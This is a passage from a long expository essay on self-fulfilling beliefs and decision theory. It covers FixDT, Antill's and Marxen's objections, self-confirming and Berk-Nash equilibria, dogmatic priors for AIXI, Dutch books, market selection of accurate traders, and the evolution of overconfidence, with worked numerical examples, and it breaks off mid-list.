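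Antill's objection works well for the toothbrush. It has a month's use left and the woman uses it every day, and this evidence is no weaker because the opposite belief would come true if she held it. The objection is less helpful to Bob, whose only evidence is that his chance of clearing the chasm will equal his credence that he will clear it. *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* has the same limitation, because it holds that rational belief involves tracking truths that do not depend on the mind, and there is no such truth about whether Bob will clear the chasm.

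Antill distinguishes reasons that show it would be good to have a belief from reasons that show it would be good if the belief were true. Suppose a climber would jump well only if he believed that he would fall to his death. He would benefit from having that belief, but he wouldn't want it to be true. Antill rejects such benefits as reasons for belief. But he argues that when a belief makes itself true, a person can work out what will happen by deciding what will happen, and that the right reasons for that decision are those that show an outcome to be good. He concludes that someone in Bob's position should believe whatever would be best if true, and that failing to do so is a mistake in reasoning about what is true.

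In practice, Antill's view is close to FixDT. On both, Bob should be confident, and both rule out the belief in a fatal fall, which would be false if the climber held it. But FixDT uses separate constraints for accuracy and value, while Antill thinks reasons about value can themselves help to show what is true.

### Acting on the belief in advance

Marxen rejects the toothbrush belief with a different argument. He says that if it is rational to believe something, it must also be rational to act as if it is probably true.

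Marxen's example is Friedrich, who knows from careful records that few of his workdays are terrible. Almost all the terrible ones were terrible because he was convinced they would be. After a terrible day, he has to spend the next day's lunch break with his therapist. Tomorrow that would mean cancelling lunch with his in-laws and buying them an expensive present to apologise. If he could rationally believe that today will be terrible, he could rationally cancel the lunch now. But a terrible day is very unlikely, so he has no good reason to cancel. Marxen concludes that the belief is irrational, even though holding it would make it true.

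Marxen's example of Friedrich is a good objection to choosing beliefs by their expected accuracy. Friedrich's chance of a terrible day is 0.05 overall, 0.99 if he expects one and 0.04 if he doesn't. He would be right 99% of the time if he expected a terrible day and 96% of the time if he didn't, so an agent who cared only about accuracy would choose to expect one and make himself miserable.

FixDT gives better advice. Credences of 0.99 and 0.04 are both roughly self-confirming, and if a terrible day is worth −10, their expected utilities are −9.9 and −0.4. Friedrich should have a credence of 0.04 and keep his lunch appointment.

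Marxen's argument is more problematic in Leap. Suppose Bob is usually timid and has a credence of 0.1 that he will clear the chasm. An excellent restaurant on the other side charges for missed bookings. As long as Bob expects to remain timid, he shouldn't book a table, so by Marxen's principle it isn't rational for him to believe that he will get across. But if he is deciding how confident to be, he shouldn't treat his timidity as settled. Once he becomes certain of success, he can book the table and jump.

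The disagreement therefore depends on whether the agent may treat her belief as a choice. Friedrich considers a terrible day unlikely partly because he predicts that he won't believe in one. FixDT does not use that prediction, because it treats his belief as the thing to be chosen. This seems right for an agent who can choose which self-confirming credence to adopt. FixDT is much less useful to the insomniac, who may know that she would sleep well if she expected to and still be unable to expect it. Evidence about which belief she is likely to have is also evidence about how she will sleep.

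Suppose the woman can choose her credence, and her chance of never using the toothbrush again is 0.02 if she expects to keep using it and 0.99 if she is convinced she won't. Credences of 0.02 and 0.99 are then both self-confirming, so both satisfy FixDT's epistemic constraint. If replacing the toothbrush early would cost her £3, the expected costs are £0.06 and £2.97, so under the instrumental constraint she should expect to keep using it. On FixDT, she still shouldn't have the strange belief, but the reason is that it would waste a toothbrush, not that she has evidence against it.

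If a dentist offered her £50 to stop using the toothbrush, then under FixDT she should become convinced that she would never use it again. This belief would be true and would lead her to throw the toothbrush away, even though forming it for £50 looks like taking a bribe. Most people would also give up the toothbrush for £50, and once they had decided to, they would believe that they would never use it again.

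## Learning which beliefs make themselves true

A FixDT agent chooses among the credences that are self-confirming according to its response function, but that function may be wrong. The agent usually has to learn it from experience, and what it experiences depends partly on what it already believes. The insomniac has rarely expected a good night, so she knows almost nothing about how she would sleep if she did.

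### The option she never tries

The same problem affects beliefs that have no influence on the facts. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The risky option succeeds 60% of the time, so it is the better choice. But she thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that its success rate is 0.6, and a 2/3 chance that the rate is 0.2. Her credence that it will succeed next time is therefore

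1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 1/3

If she looks only one step ahead, she takes the safe option. She learns nothing about the risky one, so she has the same credence next time and makes the same choice. She loses 0.1 on average each time, and a better updating rule wouldn't help, because she has nothing to update on. Her belief is false but she never tests it, like the walker who thinks every mushroom in her wood is poisonous.

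False optimism is easier to correct. Suppose the success rate is really 0.2 but she is 90% sure that it is 0.6. Her credence in success is then 0.56, so she tries the risky option. Each failure halves her odds that the rate is 0.6, because failure is twice as likely if the rate is 0.2. Two failures in a row reduce those odds from 9:1 to 2.25:1, which lowers her credence in success to about 0.48, and she goes back to the safe option.

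A little wishful thinking could therefore help the pessimist. If it multiplied the odds she assigns to success by e, her credence would rise from 1/3 to about 0.58. If she acted on this credence, she would try the risky option and eventually learn from a record of the results how good it was.

She could also explore deliberately. Suppose she has 100 choices and tests the risky option on the first ten. By her credences, she expects to lose 10 × (0.5 − 1/3), or about 1.67, during the test. She will switch to the risky option if it succeeds at least five times, which has a probability of 0.83 if its success rate is 0.6 and 0.03 if it is 0.2. Over the other 90 choices, she expects to gain about 1.91 from being able to switch, so the test is worth running. With only 50 choices, the expected gain would be about 0.85, and she would do better not to test.

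Even a patient agent can end up with a false belief. If the risky option is better, this test still has a 17% chance of giving fewer than five successes, and she may then never try that option again. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) cites earlier work on "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, which found that an agent may rationally end up with false beliefs when experimenting lowers her reward.

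### Self-confirming equilibrium

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended this idea to games in 1993. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything she observes during play. Her beliefs may still be wrong about how the others would respond to something she never does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice must be best given what the others would actually do.

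For example, two neighbours dispute a strip of land. Leaving the dispute unsettled is worth 1 to each. Either could go to an arbitrator, who would give the winner something worth 3 and the loser nothing. Each thinks the arbitrator prefers the other and that his own chance of winning is 0.2, which makes arbitration worth 0.6 to him, so neither goes.

At least one of them is mistaken. Their real chances of winning must add to 1, so one of them has a chance of at least 0.5, and arbitration is worth at least 1.5 to him. If both knew their real chances, one of them would go to arbitration. They never find out because the arbitrator never hears the case.

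"Self-confirming" has a weaker sense here than it does for credences, because the neighbours' beliefs don't affect what the arbitrator would decide. They only keep anyone from asking him. The neighbours could learn the truth by watching him settle someone else's dispute, but a similar test would not help the insomniac, because another person's sleep is not evidence of how she would sleep if she were confident.

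### People with plenty of evidence and the wrong model

Esponda and Pouzo study people who may have plenty of evidence but never consider the true explanation. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and she gives probability only to the explanations, among those she considers, that best fit the evidence her behaviour produces. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true chances. The equilibrium is named partly after the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that a Bayesian who has ruled out the truth in advance comes to believe the closest remaining alternatives.

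One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticizes a student after each performance. The quality of each performance varies randomly around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and nothing the instructor says affects the next one. But she assumes that, apart from luck and her own influence, the student will do as well as last time. Bad performances tend to be followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm.

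If she praises everything above average and criticizes everything below it, she sees an average improvement of 0.80 after criticism and an average decline of 0.80 after praise. She is therefore tempted to criticize some good performances too. If she loses 2s in reputation by criticizing a performance that is s above average, she ends up criticizing everything below about 0.88, which is 81% of performances. The average improvement after criticism is now 0.33 and the average decline after praise is 1.43. The gap between these two changes, 1.76, equals the reputation she loses by criticizing a performance of 0.88, so she has no reason to change her policy further.

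She tests her belief all the time by using both praise and criticism, but more experience of the same kind would not correct it. She could correct it by tossing a coin to decide which to use, because the average change after each would then be zero.

Esponda and Pouzo show that if people who learn this way settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour must be a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the explanations a player considers include the true one, though her evidence may not distinguish it from the others.

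### Which false explanations survive

A fixed false belief about one thing can distort what people learn about another. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, Echenique and Li (2025) model a school and a student's future employers, who have a fixed belief about her ability and use her results to learn how productive her effort is. If they underestimate her ability, they attribute her surprisingly good results to productive effort. The school then assesses her more closely, which gives her a reason to work harder.

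Overestimating her ability can lead to much larger errors. As a simple version of the model, suppose effort adds hb to her results, where h is how closely the school assesses her and b is the productivity of her effort. The true value of b is 1, but the school believes it is β and sets h to β/2. If the school overestimates her ability by 0.08, its beliefs fit her results when

β/2 = 0.08 + β²/2

The left side is what effort really adds. The right side is what the school expects effort to add, plus its mistake about her ability. The solutions are 0.8 and 0.2. If the school starts above 0.2 and keeps correcting β to fit the results, it moves to 0.8, which is close to the truth. If it starts below 0.2, it lowers β to fit the results and so assesses her less closely. With the same mistake about her ability, it then needs an even lower β to fit the new results, and β falls to the lowest value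 the school considers possible. If the school instead underestimates her ability by 0.08, the only positive solution is about 1.14.

Echenique and Li prove that in their full model, learning converges to the stable solutions and has zero probability of converging to an unstable one.

Sometimes several explanations fit the evidence equally well. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) gives the example of a worker whose career is not advancing. The worker explains this by her ability q and her circumstances c, each between 0 and 1. Her model predicts that two measures of her success will average q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a constant between 0 and 1, and both actually average 0. The model fits these averages if she has no ability (q = 0), whatever her circumstances. It also fits them if q and c both equal d, so that her circumstances exactly cancel her ability.

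After n observations, the plausible values lie within about 1/√n of a perfect fit. If her ability is zero, only q has to fit this closely, which leaves a strip of plausible values with an area proportional to 1/√n. If circumstances cancel out her ability, both q and c have to fit this closely, which leaves a patch with an area proportional to 1/n. A hundred times as much evidence therefore makes the patch about ten times less probable relative to the strip. She becomes nearly certain that she has no ability, as long as her prior is smooth and doesn't rule out any combination of q and c.

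This misleads a worker whose circumstances really do cancel out her ability. Her evidence fits both explanations perfectly, but Bayes' rule leads her to the wrong one because the right one requires more coincidences. She may then see no point in changing jobs, even though doing so could show her that she was wrong. Jin also finds that an agent who chooses actions in this way may never settle on one, even if the truth is among the possibilities she considers, because each action can produce evidence that makes another look better.

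### A prior that forbids exploration

Patience could solve the problem for the agent with the risky option, because she would lose little if a test failed. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that patience doesn't help an agent who fears that exploring will be catastrophic. Their result concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate and acts to maximise expected reward.

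*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a *dogmatic prior*. This prior gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular routine, but never rewards the agent again if it does anything else. While the agent follows the routine, this environment and an ordinary one predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes the agent's credence that deviating would end its rewards.

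Suppose the routine earns 0.5 per period and an alternative would earn 0.6 if the threat is not real. If the agent's credence in the threat is h, the alternative is worth 0.6(1 − h) per period, so the agent sticks to the routine whenever h is above 1/6. If the routine earns only 0.01, the agent sticks to it when h is above about 0.98. A sufficiently dogmatic prior can therefore make the agent keep to any computable routine that reliably earns something. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that AIXI is intelligent only relative to its prior.

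*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one remedy, Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. The agent with the risky option would try that option about a third of the time at first, and would soon learn that it was better.

But Thompson sampling is a poor policy when mistakes are irreversible. The walker would act as if her mushroom were a paddy straw, and so eat it, 80% of the time. This policy has an expected utility of about −15.6, compared with −1 for leaving the mushroom alone. Some dogmatic fears are correct, but an agent can't tell which ones without testing them.

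### Why FixDT can miss a good credence

An agent learning a response function also has to hold a credence to test it, and it then sees only what happens, not the resulting chance. Demski argues that for these reasons FixDT can't in general learn which credences are self-confirming, even if the true response function is among the hypotheses it starts with. He presents this as an informal argument, not a proof.

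Take the robot whose motor runs whenever its credence that the motor will run is above 3/4. Suppose the robot wants the motor to run, and gives weight w to a rival hypothesis on which the chance of this is always half its credence. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − w, to the true response function. For a credence x above 3/4, the robot's combined response function is

f(x) = (1 − w) + wx/2

Setting this equal to x gives

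x = (1 − w)/(1 − w/2)

If w is 0.2, x is about 0.89. This is above 3/4, so the robot can adopt that credence, and the motor runs. The true hypothesis gave the motor running a probability of 1 and the rival gave it about 0.44, so w falls to 0.1. The robot's next self-confirming credence is about 0.95. If the motor runs again, w falls to 0.05, and the robot soon learns that it has full control.

If w is 0.4, however, x is exactly 3/4, which isn't high enough to run the motor. The only credence the robot now considers self-confirming is 0. At 0, both hypotheses correctly predict every time that the motor will stay off, so w stays at 0.4 and the robot never learns that it could have run the motor.

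The robot could escape by breaking FixDT's epistemic constraint. If it adopted a credence of 0.76 when w was 0.4, its combined response function would predict a chance of 0.752, so it would break the constraint by only 0.008. The motor would run, w would fall to about 0.2, and the robot would again have a good self-confirming credence to choose. If w were 0.9, the predicted chance for the same credence would be about 0.44, and the robot would have to break the constraint by 0.32.

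A commenter on Demski's account doubts that the problem is serious. The commenter argues that nobody will ever find out whether doing a handstand with a burning banknote between one's toes would create utopia, and this isn't usually considered a flaw in decision theory. Demski accepts the comparison. The commenter adds that an agent can learn about one credence from its experience with others. A robot that has learned to control its left motor has some reason to think its right motor works the same way.

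The problem also affects markets used to choose policies. In a *futarchy*, people bet on how each policy would turn out, and the government adopts the one with the best forecast. Someone who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it will turn out badly. If the government then rejects it, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, and the bettor gets the money back.

### Stable and unstable credences

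Demski is more hopeful about stable self-confirming credences. He imagines that each hypothesis pulls the agent's credence up or down, and gains influence when the outcome matches that pull. In the earlier bank run example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 were stable and 0.6 was unstable. If the newspaper forecasts 0.12, the chance of a run is about 0.109, so a hypothesis that pulls the forecast down towards 0.1 gains influence on average. If the newspaper forecasts 0.62, the chance is about 0.624. The hypothesis that 0.6 is self-confirming is correct, but it pulls the forecast down towards 0.6, so it loses influence on average.

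This agrees with Echenique and Li's theorem, although they studied a different kind of learner. It may be bad for the agent, because an unstable credence can have much better consequences than any stable one.

The commenter replies that if the agent's hypotheses push its credence outward on both sides of a region, the agent can infer that the region contains an unstable self-confirming credence, and move its credence there to check. Demski doubts that the hypotheses needed to hold the agent there would gain enough influence to last. The newspaper could probably infer from what happened on either side that some forecast near 0.6 was self-confirming, but it would still have trouble keeping its forecast there.

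Another commenter sketches a positive result for stable credences. An agent watches two switches, one of which responds to its beliefs while the other moves at random, and it does not know which is which. Suppose the first switch is the responsive one, and goes up with a chance of 0.9 if the agent's credence that it will go up is above 1/2, and 0.1 otherwise. The agent starts by giving equal weight to both hypotheses, so for each switch it can hold a credence of

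0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

If the first switch goes up and the second goes down, the odds that the first is responsive are multiplied by 9. If the opposite happens, the odds are divided by 9, and if both switches go the same way, the odds don't change. In ten rounds, the agent can expect about four more results that multiply the odds than results that divide them, which would raise the odds to about 6,600 to 1. It then has a credence near 0.9 that the responsive switch will go up, and near 0.5 that the other will.

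This works because neither hypothesis removes the credences that would test it, whereas in the motor example the rival hypothesis has enough weight to do so.

### Biasing beliefs towards success

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience according to which people and animals act by predicting what they will do and then making the prediction come true. Their predictions are biased towards the results they want. Demski considers two ways of using this idea to make good self-confirming credences stable, and so easier to learn.

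One is to build the bias into the robot's motor. If the chance that the motor runs equals the robot's credence that it will run, no credence is stable, as in Leap. Suppose the motor instead moves the credence a fifth of the way towards the better result before acting on it. If running is better, a credence of x gives a chance of 0.2 + 0.8x, and the only self-confirming credence is 1, which is stable. But the motor now needs a way to identify the better result. Demski objects that it might as well choose the best act itself, which would be ordinary decision theory.

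The other is to bias the credence. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts how many banks will have runs each week. Its forecasts frighten depositors, so the actual number is always about 5% higher than the forecast. If the network starts at 20 and corrects its forecast each week to match the previous week's actual number, it will forecast about 33 runs after ten weeks. If it also cuts each corrected forecast by 10%, it will forecast about 11.

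The cut saves banks but makes the forecasts less accurate, and it may not work for long. Viewers who discover the policy can divide every forecast by 0.9 and will then panic as much as before. An agent whose own body responds to its credences might not face this correction, but it would still have to use the distorted credences for its other decisions.

### When many people share a belief

Stable beliefs can still change suddenly when many people are learning at once. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, model a large population that tries to predict a public signal, such as whether a leading journalist will write an optimistic or pessimistic article. The chance that the article will be optimistic equals the population's average credence that it will be. This is like Leap for a crowd, because any credence that everyone shares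 is self-confirming.

If people live forever and give every past article equal weight, they soon agree. In simulations with 500,000 people, disagreement had almost vanished after 75 articles. Everyone ended up with an accurate belief, but the credence they settled on differed between simulations. Nobody could have predicted it, because it depended on which articles happened to come first.

Bouchaud and Farmer then let people die and be replaced by newcomers with random credences. The survivors give more weight to recent articles, moving their credences a fraction λ of the way to 1 after an optimistic article and to 0 after a pessimistic one. In the main version there is one article a week, the average life lasts about 50 years, and λ is about 0.02. People now disagree forever, and their credences typically differ from the average by about 0.04. The average wanders, and over a very long time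 it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The learning rule is slightly wrong because it ignores the newcomers, who keep pulling the average credence towards 1/2. People would have trouble noticing the error, because when the average credence is 0.7, it is only about 0.004, while the random variation in a person's estimate is about 0.046. Someone would have to live for thousands of years to correct the error, and nobody in the model lives that long.

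Market prices don't solve the problem either. When people bet on the articles, the price reflects the average credence weighted by wealth, while the true chance depends on the unweighted average. Each trader also thinks the price is wrong and expects to profit from it, so she has no reason to move her credence towards it. Bouchaud and Farmer found that this betting produces great inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 0.7 (0 means equal wealth, and values near 1 mean that a few people own almost everything). Toda (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, found that they had averaged wealth over many dates before calculating this figure, and that it is about 0.88 at a single date. The traders' lasting disagreement remains after his correction.

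Sudden reversals occur when the response function is S-shaped and steep enough to have two stable self-confirming credences, one low and one high. The average credence stays near one of them for a long time, until an unusual run of articles pushes it past the unstable credence between them and it moves quickly to the other.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, gives the rate of these reversals as roughly proportional to λ exp(−A/λ), where A is a constant. If A is 0.1, reducing λ from 0.02 to 0.01 makes reversals about 300 times rarer. People in the model would therefore need to know λ very precisely to predict how often reversals happen, and they could live through decades of calm without learning whether to expect one in the next century or the next ten thousand years. Bouchaud describes models like this as plausible scenarios and says that no data clearly confirm them yet.

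## Comparing the agent with an accurate one in bets, markets and evolution

If an agent's values have affected its credences, those credences are a poor guide to how well it is doing. A fairer check is to give the same opportunities to an agent whose credences match the chances and see which does better.

### Sure losses

The patient who tilts her credence after every letter has a credence of 0.20 in good news today, and a letter about parking will raise it to about 0.40 tomorrow. A bookmaker who knows this can pay her 0.20 today for a ticket that pays 1 if the news is good, then sell it back to her tomorrow for 0.40. She thinks both prices are fair when she agrees to them, but she loses 0.20 whatever the scan shows.

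Philosophers call this a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together are certain to lose her money. If she had tilted once at the start, her credence would be 0.40 on both days, and the bookmaker would have to sell the ticket back for what he paid. The parents who keep a record can still lose money. If they know that their child will soon leave school A, their credence that A is better will fall from 0.40 to 0.08, so the bookmaker can sell them a ticket on A before the move and buy it back afterwards, gaining 0.32.

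The bookmaker can also profit when the patient is waiting for real news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a method due to David Lewis. Suppose her credence in good news is 0.40, and she thinks her next test is 53% likely to be discouraging. By Bayes' rule, a discouraging result should lower her credence to 0.25, but her tilt will take it to 0.48. The bookmaker makes two bets with her:

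- He pays her 0.25 for a ticket that pays 1 if the scan shows good news. If the test is encouraging, they cancel the bet and she returns his money.
- He sells her, for 0.12, a ticket that pays 0.23 if the test is discouraging.

If the test is encouraging, she loses the 0.12 she paid for the second ticket. If it is discouraging, she loses 0.23 by buying back the first ticket for 0.48 and wins 0.23 on the second, so she is still down 0.12.

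This can't happen to someone who conditionalizes. Each bet she accepts at a fair price has an expected value of zero by her credences at the time and, because she conditionalizes, by the credences she started with. The whole series therefore can't lose money in every case she thinks possible. Skyrms proved a result of this kind in 1987. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends the argument to evidence that had a probability of zero beforehand, where the usual formula would require dividing by zero.

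The proof works for any starting credences, including badly tilted ones. A patient who tilts once from 0.20 to 0.40 is safe from a sure loss, but she would still pay 0.40 for a ticket that is worth 0.20 on the evidence. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) mentions another Dutch book argument, for the rule that an agent should defer to the chances. Someone who knows the chance is 0.2 and pays 0.4 for the ticket may win, but she loses 0.2 on average.

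Being open to a Dutch book is also less serious than it sounds. The patient can refuse to bet, and she may never meet a bookmaker who knows how she will change her mind. A generous bookmaker who did know could reverse the bets and give her a sure gain. Van Fraassen pointed out that Lewis's method works only if she has settled in advance how she will depart from Bayes' rule. The better objection to her way of updating is that she values the same ticket inconsistently, whether or not anyone exploits this.

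The argument doesn't show which of her credences is wrong, either. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle says that, supposing her credence tomorrow will be r, her credence today should be r. She could satisfy it by moving to 0.40 before the letter comes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has taken a drug that will make him believe, in an hour, that he can fly, and he shouldn't start believing it now. Similarly, a patient who knows that letters about parking make her hopeful should keep her 0.20 and distrust tomorrow's 0.40, though a bookmaker could exploit the difference. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* calls the Dutch book argument for Reflection unwelcome and proposes an account of Dutch books on which it fails. That account leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

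A self-confirming credence is safe once the agent has settled on it, but the agent can lose money before then. Ann, who is choosing between the restaurant and the pub, starts with a credence of 0.3 that she will go to the restaurant and raises it to 1 as she deliberates. If she quoted prices along the way, a bookmaker could buy a ticket on the restaurant from her for 0.3 and sell it back for almost 1. A FixDT agent has no credence about its own act until it has chosen, so a bookmaker has no early price to exploit.

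### Repeated bets

An agent who tilts once loses money when she bets many times on similar events. Suppose a coin is fair, but a bettor who always wants heads multiplies her odds on heads by e once before each toss, which raises her credence in heads from 0.5 to about 0.73.

Before each toss, she spends all her wealth on tickets, putting a fraction q of it on heads and the rest on tails, where q is her credence in heads. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a price of m, and one that pays 1 on tails has a price of 1 − m. Heads multiplies her wealth by q/m, and tails multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − m). If the true chance of heads is p, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

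p ln(q/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

An accurate bettor has q = p. Subtracting the first bettor's growth from hers leaves

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The prices cancel out, leaving the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time weighted by the true chances. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so no one can expect faster growth by dividing her wealth differently. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace this way of betting to a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

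For the coin bettor, the loss is about 0.12 per toss. After 50 tosses, she typically has e^(−6), or about 0.25%, of the accurate bettor's wealth. The table applies the same calculation to some earlier cases, as if each agent could repeat the bet 50 times:

| | Credence | Chance | Loss per bet | Typical share of accurate bettor's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, tilted by e | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25% |
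| Coin, tilted slightly | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 78% |
| Less sensitive boss, best-scoring credence | 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.003 | 86% |
| Climber, self-confirming | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| Climber, certain of success | 1 | 0.9 | Infinite | 0 |

The climber with a credence of 0.8 loses nothing, because his credence matches the chance it produces. If he is certain that he won't fall, he bets nothing on falling, so his first fall ruins him. He has only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 jumps without falling. The expected-accuracy rule recommended this certainty under squared error, which penalizes it only mildly.

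The table shows typical wealth, which can differ greatly from average wealth. If tickets on the fair coin are fairly priced, the accurate bettor always ends up with what she started with. The hopeful bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.46 on heads and 0.54 on tails, so her average wealth also stays the same. She has about a 3% chance of being ahead after 50 tosses, though she may then be very far ahead. Someone who cared only about average winnings wouldn't mind betting this way.

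An agent who tilts her opinion of a general fact, and then learns, does much better than one who tilts her credence in every toss. The agent described earlier thought that a risky option succeeded either 60% or 20% of the time. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in the higher rate, but wishful thinking raises it to 0.58. The true rate is 20%, so her credence in it is only 0.42. If she updates by Bayes' rule and bets in proportion to her credences, her wealth will never fall below 42% of the accurate bettor's, however many bets she makes. She bets as if she had given 42% of her money to someone who knew the rate was 20% and the rest to someone who thought it was 60%. Without the wishful thinking, the guarantee would have been 67%.

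These losses come from how a bettor divides her money. Someone who knows the coin is fair but puts 73% of her wealth on heads, because she enjoys winning on heads, loses just as much. A hopeful bettor who consults a record of the evidence before betting loses nothing.

### Markets

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that competition tends to leave only firms that behave as if they were maximizing profits. Economists have similarly argued that investors with inaccurate beliefs should lose money to those with accurate ones until they have too little left to affect the market.

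Suppose two equally rich traders bet on the fair coin by dividing their wealth as above. One has a credence of 0.5 in heads and the other 0.73. The price of a ticket on heads is the average of their credences weighted by wealth, about 0.62. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 41% after heads, or rises to 65% after tails. Someone who began with equal credence in 0.5 and 0.73 as the chance of heads, and updated by Bayes' rule, would have these same credences in 0.5 after the toss. Over many tosses, almost all the wealth goes to the accurate trader and the price approaches 0.5.

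Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that when all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, notes that if no trader does this, the richest traders need not be the most accurate. He let traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy, and found that if they are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only traders with accurate beliefs survive, meaning that their share of the wealth does not shrink to zero. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome.

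Traders give up wealth in outcomes they think will never happen. Someone who is sure that the chance of heads is 0.73 is also sure that about 73% of a long series of tosses will be heads. She will therefore trade away everything she would have if the figure were 50% in return for more if it is 73%. If it turns out to be 50%, she is left with nothing.

These results hold only if total consumption stays within fixed limits. They depend on the traders' patience but not on their attitudes to risk. For traders with logarithmic utility, an optimist who loses 0.12 per toss and saves 96% of her wealth each time will outlast an accurate trader who saves less than about 85%.

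Traders don't need to know the truth at the start to win. Blume and Easley found that Bayesians who give the truth some credence do better than comparable traders who don't update by Bayes' rule, and that Bayesians who consider a simpler range of possibilities do better than those who consider a more complex one. A trader who started out hopeful and then conditionalized could therefore survive, as in the example with the 42% guarantee, but one who kept tilting would not. In later work on asset prices, however, Blume and Easley showed that the survival conditions in these three papers are necessary but not sufficient.

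Eliminating inaccurate traders can even make prices less accurate. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.5 and two equally rich traders have credences of 0.4 and 0.65. The price starts at 0.525, because their errors nearly cancel. The first trader is slightly more accurate, so she ends up with all the money and the price moves to 0.4. Massari makes this criticism of earlier models in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* and suggests that some traders may partly adjust their beliefs towards the market price.

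If markets are incomplete, accurate traders may disappear. Blume and Easley describe optimists who push up the price of an asset so far that accurate traders prefer to spend more of their money now. The accurate traders are doing what is best for them, but the optimists save more and eventually hold the wealth. A trader's survival is therefore not a good measure of her welfare.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, found another exception in a model where total wealth has no upper limit and traders consume only at the end. If traders have logarithmic utility, an inaccurate one never survives. But if they are more cautious than that, a trader with accurate beliefs holds fewer shares than would make her wealth grow fastest. An equally cautious but moderately optimistic trader holds more shares, so her wealth grows faster and the accurate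 trader dies out. With a relative risk aversion of 2 (logarithmic utility has 1) and dividends whose annual growth has a standard deviation of 15%, this happens if the optimist overestimates that growth by up to 4.5 percentage points. If she is more optimistic than that, or at all pessimistic, she dies out instead.

An accurate trader with logarithmic utility would also hold the fastest-growing portfolio, so the optimist's false belief is useful only because it offsets her caution. Kogan and colleagues note that their irrational trader behaves exactly like one with accurate beliefs and a utility function that depends on which state occurs.

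The exception also depends on when traders consume. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) assumed that traders consume throughout and proved that more accurate traders dominate if either total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded. If both are unbounded, an inaccurate trader can survive when risk aversion grows fast enough compared with the errors in her forecasts.

A pessimistic trader can still distort prices long after she has lost nearly all her wealth. In a simple example from the 2004 paper, a share pays almost nothing in the worst case. The pessimist has very little money and spends most of it on claims that pay out in the worst cases. Everyone else would be desperate for money in those cases, so even her small purchases make such claims much more expensive, and the price of the share relative to a safe bond falls by about half.

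Some wishful beliefs also do their holders little harm because other people's beliefs are accurate. In *Choosing to Disagree*, Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2024) model investors who choose beliefs partly for the pleasure of expecting to do well. An investor who thinks that other people know little expects to profit from trading against them, so she ignores the information in prices. When prices are very informative, almost all investors ignore them, but the few who use them help to keep them accurate. Because prices are then nearly right, ignoring them rarely leads to an expensive mistake.

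### Fights over a prize

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) ask whether overconfidence could spread by natural selection or imitation. In their model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger wins the prize. If neither does, neither gets anything.

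Each individual overestimates or underestimates her rival's strength by a fixed amount ε, with equal probability. She may also misjudge her own strength by an amount k, which is positive if she is overconfident. She claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger. Individuals who do well become more common.

When r is more than 1.5 times c, the only stable population is one where everybody overestimates her own strength by ε. When r is between a third of c and 1.5 times c, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and an unbiased population is also stable if ε is small enough. When r is below a third of c, everybody may be underconfident. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence takes over once r exceeds about 0.7c, and an unbiased population is stable only at a single ratio of r to c.

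A short calculation explains the figure of 1.5. Suppose everyone is overconfident by ε, and an individual's rival looks to her slightly stronger than she is. If the errors are small compared with the usual differences in strength, the chance that he really is stronger is about equal to the chance that she has overestimated him.

- If he is stronger, he will claim the prize, and she will lose c by fighting him.
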